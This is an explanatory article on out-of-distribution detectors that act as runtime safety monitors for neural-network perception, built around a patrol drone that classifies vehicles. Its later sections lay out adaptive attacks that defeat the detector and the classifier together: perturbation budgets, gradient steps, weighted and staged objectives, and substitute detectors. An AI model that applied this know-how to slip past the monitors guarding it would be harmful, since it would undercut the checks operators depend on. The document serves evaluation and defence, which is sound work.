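# Out-of-distribution detection for learned perception under deliberate adversarial manipulation

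## Runtime monitors for learned perception and the opponent who studies them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the data on which the model was trained. A program that does this, called a novelty detector or OOD detector, gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. Engineers run these detectors alongside the neural networks that process images for vehicles, robots and aircraft, because those networks can fail without any outward sign when their inputs stop resembling their training images. Most research tests the detectors against accidental changes, such as new weather, a new kind of object or a faulty lens. Much of the evidence from these tests does not carry over to an opponent who studies the detector and sets out to defeat it.

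### A drone that classifies vehicles

A patrol drone might photograph a road from above and label each vehicle as a car, van, bus or truck. A flight program uses the labels to decide which vehicle to follow and how low to fly. A learned perception model, which is a neural network, produces the labels from the pixels. Its developers adjusted millions of internal numbers until its answers matched the labels on thousands of training photographs, without writing any rules for what makes a vehicle a truck.

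For each photograph, the network computes one raw score per class, z₁ to z₄. The softmax then converts these scores into shares that add up to 100%, where the share of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all four classes. If a combine harvester comes into view and the training photographs contained none, its size and boxy outline might produce raw scores of 7 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for the other two classes, which the softmax turns into 99.6% for truck. The softmax compares the four classes only with one another, so it leaves no share for "none of these", and training never penalised a confident answer about a harvester. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, noted that networks tend to give confident answers even for irrelevant or unrecognisable images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich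 (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, warned that this can make the shares useless as estimates of confidence.

An input can be unfamiliar even if it doesn't show a new class of object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign reader for European cars to show that trouble can start both inside and outside a system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A Chinese sign is outside that domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may barely appear in the training images. The network may also fail to learn a particular sign because of how its developers set up the training. In covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while the correct label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a truck covered in snow is still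 a truck. Both the harvester and the snowy truck count as unfamiliar here because they come from a different source than the training data.

### Runtime assurance

Nobody can prove that the drone's network is right about every possible photograph, so engineers add safeguards. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control from an unverified component to a verified one when a stated condition fails. The drone's fallback might be a small autopilot that stops following vehicles, climbs to a safe height and flies home by satellite navigation, without using any vehicle labels.

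*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the unverified component was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and in less than ten seconds the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed no model of why the pilot was flying badly, and this makes the architecture attractive for neural networks too. Hobbs and colleagues explain that proving the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the proof.

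The fallback can also be much less capable than what it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the fallback be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the promise of runtime assurance as separation, meaning that the safety case attaches to the gate and not to the learned component behind it. It warns that nobody had stated precisely when this promise holds, and that a widely used certification pattern breaks it.

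The monitor also has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't violated any rule yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Unlike the F-16 system, which monitored the aircraft's state, a novelty detector monitors the input image. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins that used both kinds of monitor. A network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating the position of the centre line from camera images. The team deliberately trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened. Two of them estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the camera, one using satellite navigation and the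 other using inertial sensors. A third found the line in the image by conventional image processing. Another checked whether the image resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could recover after a temporary command to slow down or halt. Because this last monitor uses the same image as the network it guards, an opponent who controls the image can affect both.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

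Suppose the drone's detector gives scores from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less familiar. Here are ten invented ones.

| What the drone photographs | Kind of input | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | familiar | 12 |
| Road sweeper | unfamiliar | 15 |
| Van | familiar | 18 |
| Bus | familiar | 25 |
| Truck | familiar | 31 |
| Truck under snow | unfamiliar | 44 |
| Horse-drawn cart | unfamiliar | 55 |
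| Car half hidden by a tree | familiar | 58 |
| Boat on a trailer | unfamiliar | 79 |
| Combine harvester | unfamiliar | 91 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector raises an alarm for every score above 50. The half-hidden car is the only one of the five familiar inputs to trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 20%. Two of the five unfamiliar inputs, the road sweeper and the snowy truck, trigger no alarm, so the miss rate is 40%. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms and more misses.

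To compare detectors, researchers fix one of the two errors and report the other. The miss rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If S is the score, the threshold τ is the smallest value for which Pr(S ≤ τ | familiar) is at least 0.95, and the miss rate is Pr(S ≤ τ | unfamiliar). With only five familiar inputs, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so τ rises to 58. It then also accepts the sweeper, the snowy truck and the cart, so the miss rate is 60%.

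AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar input gets a more familiar score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. The table holds 25 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The sweeper scores above one familiar vehicle, the snowy truck and the cart each score above four, and the boat and the harvester each score above all five. So 19 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 76%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, an older detector reached an AUROC of 95.3% but accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% setting. Their method reduced that to 4.3%.

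Papers usually report the miss rate at 95% as "FPR95", for false positive rate, but readers can badly misread it because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues call familiar inputs positive, so their false positive is a miss, meaning an unfamiliar input that got through. Hendrycks and colleagues call unfamiliar inputs positive, so their false positive is a false alarm. Their definition requires the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, which in the table means all five. The threshold must then be below 15, which causes false alarms on four of the five familiar vehicles. The same ten scores therefore give an FPR95 of 60% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

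Recent papers still differ on what the metric counts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts misses, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts false alarms and cites Liang and colleagues among the earlier users of the metric. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, states both conventions.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

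An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines it as an altered image that is close to a natural one but that the classifier labels differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004, before modern image networks. In 2013 two groups independently found that attackers could make adversarial examples efficiently by computing how each part of the input affects the output, then changing the input in the direction that serves them.

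We can measure how close two images are by the number of pixels that changed, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the images, or the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). The perturbation budget, ε, is the most the attacker may change the image under the chosen measure. Cameras commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and a typical L∞ budget is 8 of those steps, about 3% of the range, which a person looking at the photograph would rarely notice.

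An attacker facing a drone with a novelty detector must fool both the classifier and the detector. Altering an image so that the classifier reports "bus" instead of "truck" doesn't help if the change also sets off the detector's alarm. The attacker may also start with a vehicle absent from the training set, such as a harvester or a weapon carrier, and try to make it score like an ordinary truck.

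### What the opponent knows, changes and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three by what the attacker knows. A zero-knowledge attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, and can build a similar one to practise on. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. The last two are adaptive attackers, who design inputs to fool both the perception model and the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested all three attackers on ten published detectors of adversarial examples, which are closely related to novelty detectors, and adaptive attacks defeated every one.

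Tests of *TriScore* (2026), a novelty detector that combines several scores, show how much an attacker gains from knowing about the detector. The testers set it to a 5% false alarm rate and measured the share of images that an attack made both misclassified and undetected. When the attack targeted only the classifier, the share ranged from 16% to 77% across four networks. They then added the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises, and at the most effective weighting the share rose to between 86% and 99%. On the network that had held up best, it rose from 16.3% to 99.3%. With too much weight on the detector, the attack stopped fooling the classifier and the share fell below 25% on all four networks, so testing only that setting would have made the defence look strong.

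An attacker may not need full access to evade a detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that an attacker has changed by at least a set amount without changing the classifier's answer. The attack also pulled the network's internal features back towards those of normal images. It evaded a second detector, fitted on separate data, just as well as the one it had targeted, so the attacker needed to know only that the detector measured distance between features. Keeping the parameters of the drone's detector secret therefore protects little if the opponent can guess the method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a different kind of limited access, the black-box setting, in which the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers but knows little or nothing else about the system.

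Attackers also differ in what they can alter. Changing pixels gives the finest control but requires access to the image between the camera and the neural network. Changing an object's surface requires only paint or a printed sheet, but the pattern has to work from whatever angle and distance the drone sees it. An opponent may also rearrange the scene, with a decoy beside the road or a net over the truck. Digital signatures on the camera's images would block the pixel attack but not the paint attack, because an image of a painted truck is authentic. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) makes the same point about mobile networks, where a handset that accurately reports a condition its owner has deliberately caused passes every cryptographic check.

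The opponent may seek evasion or a forced alarm. In evasion, an unfamiliar or manipulated input passes as familiar, and the network keeps control when it should not. In a forced alarm, the detector flags an input it should accept, and the drone turns for home. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, evasion violates the system's integrity, and a forced alarm is closest to an attack on its availability. A forced alarm can do harm even though the fallback is designed to be safe. Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway among the safety requirements for the taxiing aircraft. Al-Eryani writes that an adversary who can drive the system to its trigger point "owns the switch", so anyone who can send the drone home with a bedsheet can stop it from patrolling.

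### Chance and choice

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 unfamiliar photographs at random and the detector misses 20. The estimated miss rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and it will hold in service as long as the drone's images come from the same source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, makes this kind of statistical claim when it says its detectors find unfamiliar data with few false alarms. Such claims describe an average over inputs that arrive by chance.

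An opponent chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random, so what matters is the share of photographs x for which *some* change δ within the budget gives S(x + δ) ≤ τ. This share is at least the ordinary miss rate, and the test on 2,000 photographs puts no upper limit on it. Each of the 1,980 photographs that the detector caught may have a neighbour, a few brightness steps away, that it would accept. More random testing would not find those neighbours, because there are too many variants to search. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, and a budget of 8 steps up or down allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of permitted variants has more than 36,000 digits. An attacker who follows the gradient of the score can reach a variant that the detector accepts in a modest number of steps.

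Chance failures are also scattered. The drone takes many frames, and if the detector misses the harvester in one, it may well detect it in the next. An adversarial pattern that works from most angles can make the detector miss a vehicle in frame after frame, and its maker can put the pattern on every vehicle in a convoy.

The guarantees of runtime assurance have the same gap. Every statement of them that Al-Eryani knows of assumes that the monitor's error is either zero or random. If the error is random, an engineer can use its rate to calculate a bound on the risk. This is how commercial aviation can require certain failures to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of one in a billion. An engineer can't calculate such a bound when an adversary chooses the error, because the error then has no rate.

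## How a novelty detector turns an image into an alarm

Most current novelty detectors are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Some compute the novelty score from the classifier's output, some from its intermediate features, and some from a separate network trained only on familiar images. With any of these methods, some unfamiliar images will get scores typical of familiar ones.

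### Scores from the output layer

The standard baseline is maximum softmax probability, the largest of the classifier's softmax shares. If a higher score means less familiar, the novelty score is

S(x) = 1 − max exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The energy score uses the same exponentials but doesn't convert them into shares:

S(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for car. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The truck's share is 148.4 / 152.1, or 97.6%, so the softmax novelty score is the remaining 2.4%. The energy score is −log 152.1, or −5.02.

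A second photograph might get raw scores of 8, 4 and 3. Each is 3 higher than before, so every exponential is about 20 times larger and the shares stay the same. The energy score falls to −8.02. If the first photograph shows a combine harvester and the second a truck, the energy score distinguishes them but the softmax score doesn't. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce lower raw scores. Neither detector could distinguish a harvester with raw scores of 8, 4 and 3 from the truck.

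The two scores also treat ambiguous images differently. If a half-hidden vehicle could be a truck or a bus, the raw scores might be 8, 8 and 0. The softmax novelty score rises to 50%, while the energy score is −8.69, which rates the image as more familiar than the clear photograph of a truck. The energy score is right here, because trucks and buses are both familiar.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how much this confusion weakens the softmax score. The study tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 90.7% when separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 67.7% when the classifier had mislabelled the familiar images. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector fell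 only from 89.1% to 84.0%. The softmax score therefore partly measures how hard an image is to classify, and a threshold that catches more unfamiliar objects will also flag many familiar ones in awkward poses or poor light.

### Distances between features

Just before its output layer, a classifier represents the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector, φ(x). In ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 entries. Images that share the features the classifier has learned to detect have similar vectors, so a detector can measure how far a new image's vector lies from those of the training images.

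The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the training data's own spread. Engineers compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class i and one covariance matrix C, which describes how features vary around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = min over i of (φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ)

Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the truck mean along the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, because familiar images rarely vary that much in that direction. A recent variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the distance.

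This method treats each class as a single cloud around its mean. If the training photographs show trucks only from the side and from directly above, their features may form two clouds with the mean in the empty gap between them. An unfamiliar image that lands in the gap would then get an excellent score. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by storing the training vectors and measuring the distance to the k-th closest one:

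S(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ₍ₖ₎‖

Here φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector, and all vectors have length one. This detector instead has trouble with objects that appear only rarely in the training set. If k is 10 and the set contains three photographs of tanker trucks, the tenth neighbour of a new tanker is some other vehicle, and the detector may raise a false alarm.

Both distances depend on features the classifier learned for a different purpose. Learning to separate trucks from buses and cars does not require a network to represent the load on a truck's bed. If a truck carrying a rocket launcher has nearly the same feature vector as one carrying gravel, no distance between feature vectors can separate them.

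Other detectors modify or combine these quantities. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, because unfamiliar images often produce them. ViM combines the features with the raw class scores.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood

Generative detectors model the familiar images directly, without using the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code. Because it practised only on familiar images, it should redraw unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image x and the redrawn version x̂, summed over all pixels:

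S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The sum gives every pixel the same weight, whether or not it matters for the task. A small weapon on a large truck adds little to the error, while harmless fine detail such as foliage can add a lot. An autoencoder may also redraw some unfamiliar images well, especially smooth and simple ones, so the detector classifies them as familiar.

Other generative models assign each image a probability density p(x), and the score is −log p(x). Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that raw likelihoods are known to be unreliable for this task. Even an exact density would not solve the problem, for reasons given later.

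Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a separate network for detection alone. The network f maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points of familiar images towards a fixed centre c. The score is

S(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖²

Training uses no unfamiliar images, so it never pushes them away from the centre, c. The network could minimise its training error by mapping every image to c, which would make the detector useless. Designers prevent this by restricting the network's structure, for example by removing the constant terms from its layers.

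### Calibrating the alarm

A distance of 16 or an energy of −8 means little until someone compares it with the scores of familiar images. Conformal calibration does this in a way that limits the false alarm rate. Engineers set aside n familiar images that they did not use for training and compute their scores. When a new image arrives with score s, the detector counts how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high and computes a p-value:

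p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if the image's p-value, p, is at or below a chosen limit α, such as 5%. Suppose two of 19 calibration images score at least as high as the new image. Then p is 3/20, or 15%, and the detector accepts the image. With a 5% limit, only an image that scores higher than all 19 sets off the alarm, because its p-value is 1/20.

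The limit on false alarms requires the 20 images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If the new image is familiar, it is then no more likely than any of the other 19 to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. In general,

Pr(p ≤ α | familiar) ≤ α

This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any score and any kind of image. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 19 images can produce a detector with a much higher false alarm rate, though larger sets reduce this risk.

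The argument does not depend on how unfamiliar images score, so it does not limit misses. A detector that ignored the image and used a random number between 0 and 1 as its score would still meet the bound on false alarms. With α at 5%, it would flag 5% of familiar images and miss 95% of unfamiliar ones. The miss rate is Pr(p > α | unfamiliar), and engineers can only estimate it by testing on unfamiliar images. If an opponent lowers a harvester's score to the middle of the calibration scores, its p-value will be near 50% and the detector will miss it, even though the bound still holds.

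The bound doesn't protect against forced alarms either, because an image of a familiar truck painted to raise its score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The same is true of an image of an ordinary truck in winter if all the calibration images were taken in summer.

### Pooling evidence over successive frames

A drone that checks 20 frames a second with a 5% limit could average one false alarm every second. To avoid this, a detector can combine the p-values of several frames before deciding. One method multiplies together a factor for each frame:

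M = product of b · pᵢ^(b − 1), for a fixed b between 0 and 1

When b is 0.5, each frame multiplies M by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 1% multiplies M by 5, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 81% reduces it to 56% of its previous value. Five frames in a row at 1% raise M from 1 to 3,125.

If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent familiar images, each factor averages 1. M is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. To avoid choosing b, engineers can average M over all values of b from 0 to 1.

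Video frames are not independent, however. If glare gives a familiar truck a high score in one frame, the next ten frames will probably score high too, and M will grow as if they were ten separate pieces of evidence. The mathematical limit on false alarms then no longer applies.

### The Vanderbilt detectors

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt University built detectors from these parts and tested them on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second network applied the brakes. The car approached at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. The training images contained little or no rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100). Rain changed only the images, not the road surface or the brakes. In one test drive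 with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

They trained two detectors on the same 8,160 images as the distance network and calibrated them on another 2,040. The first used a variational autoencoder, which can redraw each image in several slightly different ways. The detector computed a p-value for each redrawn version, pooled them, and kept a running total over time:

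Tₜ = max(0, Tₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The constant δ keeps the total near zero in familiar conditions, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The second detector used deep SVDD and pooled p-values over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames.

The rain stayed within the training range in 108 test drives and exceeded it in 92. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 familiar drives and missed none of the 92 unfamiliar ones. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres. The SVDD detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame and the autoencoder took about 37 milliseconds for ten redrawn versions, both within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

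These counts are encouraging, but the researchers tuned the settings behind them to keep delays short and false alarms rare. Even if the settings had been fixed in advance, zero misses in 92 independent drives would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%.

In the journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) also correct the theory. The first paper had treated the p-values of the redrawn images as independent and uniformly distributed. They explain that this is wrong because the redrawn images depend on the input and don't come from the same source as the calibration images. They also state that successive camera frames are not exchangeable. The pooled alarms are therefore supported only by test results, and their false alarm rate has no proven limit.

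That version added recorded drives from a Ford test vehicle. The familiar drives were on freeways in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar ones were on residential streets in sunny weather. There were no false alarms in 50 familiar drives and at most one miss in 50 unfamiliar ones. The two sets differed in both weather and road type, which probably made them easier to tell apart than if only one had changed.

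Reconstruction error can be high even on a familiar road. In the simulator, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign poorly, which raised the novelty score. The researchers reduced this effect by giving more weight to pixels that influenced the distance estimate, but this increased the autoencoder's average delay from about 18–20 frames to 21–24.

In another test, two black lines painted on a simulated road steered a self-driving car off course. The detectors caught all 105 attacks, 69 of which caused a crash. The attacks targeted only the driving network, so the test does not show how well the detectors would do against an adaptive attacker who also tried to evade them.

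### Tuning on outlier data

Engineers can set a threshold using only familiar images, but most detectors have other settings, such as the number of neighbours k or the cap in ReAct. Researchers usually choose these by testing on a set of unfamiliar images, and which set they use can change the results considerably.

Mondal and colleagues compared several ways to tune five detectors without a supplied outlier set. They tested a nearest-neighbour detector for ImageNet on unfamiliar images of plants and animals from iNaturalist. Its AUROC was 63.8% when they tuned k on images of random noise and 86.4% when they tuned it on slightly perturbed familiar images. The classifier and test images were the same both times.

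One tuning method makes stand-in outliers from the training data. It removes some classes at random, retrains the classifier on the rest, and tunes the detector to flag the missing classes as outliers. It repeats this with different random choices and averages the results. The method helped most with detectors that have several settings, while gains for detectors with a single setting were smaller and less consistent. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a detector with seven settings reached an AUROC of 83.2% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 67.6% after tuning on noise. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the same detector did best with the new method on three of five test sets and with tuning on noise on the other two.

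A detector with many settings can also learn to recognise the particular outliers it was tuned on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this by tuning detectors in two ways. In the first, they tuned the detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they tuned it only on unfamiliar datasets other than the one used in the test.

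For ImageNet, a linear score fitted to the classifier's features reached an AUROC of 98.9% in the first test and 91.7% in the second. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. A simple score with no settings, based on the size and spread of the Mahalanobis distances to the classes, beat that second result with 80.8%. Training on outliers had therefore made the detector worse at recognising new ones. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set, as is conventional, caused no such loss.

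Lee and Kang also tried leaving out classes, as Mondal and colleagues had proposed. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than the score with no settings, and the constant chosen this way varied about tenfold between random splits.

The tests on new datasets are more relevant to a drone facing an opponent. The drone's developers can tune the detector on photographs of harvesters and boats, but the opponent may send a vehicle that resembles neither, which can lower the detector's performance even if the opponent doesn't try to evade it.

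### Performance without an attacker

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar images into near sets, which resemble the familiar data, and far sets, which differ more obviously. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The softmax results below come from *AOE* (2026). The nearest-neighbour results, which use conventional tuning, come from Mondal and colleagues.

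| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 82.4% |

Detectors built on models that match images with text can do better on easy cases. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other words. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 100% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on CIFAR-100.

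*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on full-size photographs using EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier. The table gives the best result on each set of unfamiliar images, which an operator could achieve by knowing in advance which detector would work best.

| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% | 98.8% |
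| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard, classes similar to familiar ones | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, mislabelled ImageNet images | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last set contains 655 images that ImageNet's original annotators mistakenly placed in one of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". Even the best detector accepted almost two thirds of these images as familiar. Models that match images with text lowered the miss rate to about 51% when a language model supplied names of objects similar to the familiar ones. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best of these models missed only 6%. The models could represent the difference, but the detector needed the names of the unfamiliar objects to use it.

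Performance also depends on how developers trained the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues found no detector that was best for all 56 versions of ResNet-50. Detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. Beyond that, training methods that raised accuracy tended to make detection slightly worse. The pairing of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. To measure the damage an attack does, researchers therefore need a clean result for the same detector, classifier and test images.

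## Digital attacks on the novelty score, in both directions

The results in the last section are for images that were not chosen to fool the detector. An attacker who can edit an image between the camera and the neural network can fool it far more often than chance would, because most novelty scores change smoothly as the pixels change. The attacker can therefore compute which small edits lower the score of an unfamiliar image, and use the same calculation to raise the score of a familiar one.

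### How small changes add up

The gradient of a score S lists a slope gᵢ for each pixel value: the amount by which the score changes when that value rises by one brightness step. For a small change δ to the image x,

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If the attacker may change each value by up to ε steps, the novelty score can rise by at most about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where gᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to value i. The attacker achieves this by raising every value with a positive slope and lowering every value with a negative one. Doing the opposite lowers the score by about the same amount.

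Suppose the drone's image has 30,000 values and one brightness step in any of them moves the score by 0.0002 points, up or down. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can shift the score by 8 × 30,000 × 0.0002 = 48 points. In the earlier table of ten vehicles, where the alarm threshold was 50, this would take the hatchback from 12 to 60 and the combine harvester from 91 to 43. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by only 0.3 points. A detector can therefore be stable under camera noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than that noise.

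The slopes of a real score change as the pixels change, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each one. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), also brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. Some detectors contain operations with no useful slope, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. Attackers get around this by running the real operation but computing the slopes from a smooth approximation of it.

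### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Lowering the score is enough if the attacker only wants a harvester to pass as familiar. An attacker who wants the drone to report a truck as a bus must also change the label. The usual approach combines both aims in one objective:

maximise L(x + δ) − λ · S(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier assigns the correct class a low probability. The weight λ sets how much the detector counts in the attack, from λ = 0, where the attacker ignores the detector, to very large λ, where the attacker ignores the classifier.

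The attacker hardly needs the second term against a detector based on the largest softmax share, because an attack that drives the share for "bus" to 99.9% also cuts the softmax novelty score to 0.1%. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured this on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a PGD attack that ignored the detector. The softmax score's AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones was 37% with a budget of 2 brightness steps and 2.3% with a budget of 8, so the detector usually rated attacked images as more familiar than clean ones.

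Detectors based on feature distance often catch these attacks, because an image that the classifier wrongly labels "bus" may not have the features of a typical bus. To evade them, the attacker usually has to include S in the objective.

### A one-dimensional example

A detector can catch every image from one attack and none from another, even when both attacks can change an image by up to the same amount. To see why, suppose a single number x describes each image. Familiar trucks lie near 2 and familiar buses near 8. The classifier reports "truck" below 5 and "bus" above 5. The novelty score is the distance from x to the nearer of 2 and 8, and the detector flags the image when the score exceeds 2.

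The attacker starts with a truck at x = 3 and may move it by up to 10. The point x = 8 would defeat both programs, since the classifier reports "bus" there and the novelty score is zero. Whether the attacker finds it depends on the objective. Let L be x − 5, which increases as the truck moves right, and let the attacker follow the slope of L − λS in small steps.

| Weight λ | Final x | Label | Novelty score | Outcome |
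|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | bus | 5 | alarm |
| 0.5 | 13 | bus | 5 | alarm |
| 2 | 2 | truck | 0 | no alarm, but the label is still right |
| 0, then 2 | 8 | bus | 0 | wrong label and no alarm |

With a low weight, the attack passes through the region of familiar buses and keeps going, because raising the classifier's confidence in "bus" still improves its objective. With a high weight, it moves back to the nearest familiar truck and stays there. An attacker can succeed by fooling the classifier first and then targeting the detector, which moves the input back from 13 to 8. A tester who tried only these weights would miss this attack and wrongly conclude that nobody can fool the classifier and the detector at once.

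Another remedy is to stop rewarding confidence once the label has changed. If L stops growing at x = 6, a weight of 0.5 moves the attack directly to 8. The detector is the same in every row of the table, so a high detection rate may only mean that the tester chose a poor objective.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used both remedies in their study of ten detectors. Their classifier loss compares raw scores and stops improving once the target class leads by a set margin κ:

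ℓ(x) = max(highest raw score among the other classes − raw score of the target class, −κ)

Kernel density estimation, one of the ten detection methods Carlini and Wagner attacked, resembles a modern feature-distance detector. It measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in feature space. Carlini and Wagner first altered an image to fool the classifier. Starting from that result, they then evaded the detector by adding a penalty for low density, which fell to zero once the image looked more typical than half the training images.

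On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack worked but required larger changes. The average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the alteration. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attack that ignored it, which in 80% of cases produced an image with a higher density than the original photograph. Attackers didn't need the full training set either. On MNIST, an attacker who built a substitute detector from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with the same amount of change.

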